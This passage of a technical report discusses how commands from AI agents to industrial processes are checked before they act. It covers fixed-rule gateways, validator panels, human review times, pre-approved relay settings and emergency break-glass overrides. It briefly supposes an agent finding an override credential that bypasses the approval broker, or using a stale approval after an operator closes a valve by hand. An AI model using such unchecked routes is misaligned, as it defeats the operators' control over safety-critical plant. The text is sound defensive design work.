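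An operator could also make the rule depend on which way the command moves the plant. When the water is above 7 m, the gateway could accept an order to reduce the inflow even if its approval had expired, but require a current approval for any increase. When the water is low, it would do the reverse. This works at the tank because engineers can say which direction is safe at each level. It is harder in a grid, where opening a breaker can relieve one line and overload another.

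### Which checks fit which process

A process that needs a faster response allows less checking. In the prototype of the Sovereign Assurance Boundary, approval by fixed rules took a median of 1.84 milliseconds. Malik and colleagues measured a similar time in real operations at Microsoft.

The figures for a panel are less consistent. He and Yu report a median of 185 milliseconds for a panel of three in one paper, and 1.45 to 4.12 seconds for panels of two to seven in another. Panel size can't explain the difference, because even two validators took 1.45 seconds. The slower figures are a safer basis for planning, and the slowest responses matter more than the median. In the slower experiment, He and Yu set a 20-second timeout for each validator call.

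The time available to act varies widely between physical processes. Great Britain's Grid Code requires protection on 400 kV lines to clear a fault within 80 milliseconds. In continental Europe, the EU's 2017 guideline on electricity transmission system operation requires the first reserves to respond in full within 30 seconds of a large change in frequency, and forbids operators to delay the start of the response artificially. In water treatment, the World Health Organization's drinking-water guidelines call for at least 30 minutes of contact with chlorine, so a plant has roughly that long to correct a wrong dose before the water leaves the contact tank.

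| Process | Deadline | Fixed rules | Panel of validators | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a fault on a 400 kV line | 80 milliseconds | Only with a guaranteed maximum delay | Too slow | Too slow |
| Stabilising grid frequency | 30 seconds for the full response | Fast enough | Unsuitable, because it delays the start | Too slow |
| Correcting a chlorine dose | About 30 minutes | Fast enough | Fast enough | Usually fast enough |
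| Changing a firewall rule | Set by the operator | Fast enough | Fast enough | Fast enough unless an outage is under way |

The median of 1.84 milliseconds doesn't show that the rules are suitable for fault protection, because protection has to meet its deadline every time and He and Yu's measurement involved no real network. For the chlorine dose, the typical human review of 12 minutes is fast enough, but He and Yu assume that one in 20 reviews would take over 45 minutes, so the plant would need an automatic limit on the dose for those cases. He and Yu restrict their panel to slow changes such as configuration, access rights and migrations, and exclude decisions that software must make in milliseconds.

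For the fastest processes, people can approve the settings instead of each action. Protection engineers already calculate and approve a relay's settings in advance, and the relay then acts by itself. If an agent proposes new settings, a panel and several engineers can take days to review them.

But this makes the gap between check and use much longer. A relay may respond to a fault in November using a setting that engineers approved in March. If the company has connected a new power station in the meantime, the relay may disconnect the wrong line. The certificate for the change was valid when the broker used it in March, and nobody checks it again when the fault occurs.

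Shajari's distinction between valid and applicable evidence would be useful here. The operator could record which grid layout the engineers assumed, and have software flag the setting when the layout changes. The engineers could then review the setting before the next fault. The software would have to keep checking for as long as the setting is in force, but it wouldn't have to respond within milliseconds.

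### Emergency overrides

Sometimes operators can't wait for any of these checks. An emergency override, often called "break-glass" access, lets a person act without the usual approval. According to He and Yu, it is necessary when the panel can't form, the model services are down, or only immediate action will keep a service safe or available. They want strong authentication, a limit on how often people can use the override, a log of every use and a review afterwards.

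The later paper by He and Yu is stricter about emergency changes, because a change that bypasses the Sovereign Assurance Boundary leaves no record of the evidence behind it or the identity responsible. It proposes sending emergency changes through the same airlock and broker, with narrow permissions, certificates that expire quickly, and a mandatory replay of each decision afterwards. If somebody abuses this arrangement, the controller cancels the pending certificates and blocks the keys involved.

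This works when the usual reviewers are too slow or the validators are unavailable. It can't work when the broker has failed, so an operator also needs a credential that bypasses the broker. Complete mediation is supposed to remove unchecked routes like this one, and an agent that found the credential could use it too. The credential should therefore be kept where no agent can reach it, for example in a safe that two people must open together.

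Overrides also become a habit if they are much easier than normal approval. When a signature takes 12 minutes and an override takes one minute, engineers under pressure will be tempted to call more situations emergencies. The number of overrides is therefore a useful measure of whether the normal process is fast enough. A strict limit on overrides is reasonable for a cloud platform, but in a plant it could block a critical command late in a long crisis. In a plant, reaching the limit should alert a supervisor but still let the command through.

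At the water tank, the override can be a handwheel on the valve, which needs no certificate and works when every computer has failed. But if the shift operator closes the valve by hand and the control system doesn't register it, the agent may still hold a valid approval to open it. He and Yu's design cancels active certificates when an operator reverses a change by hand, which would prevent the agent from using that approval, but only if a sensor on the valve reports that somebody has turned it.
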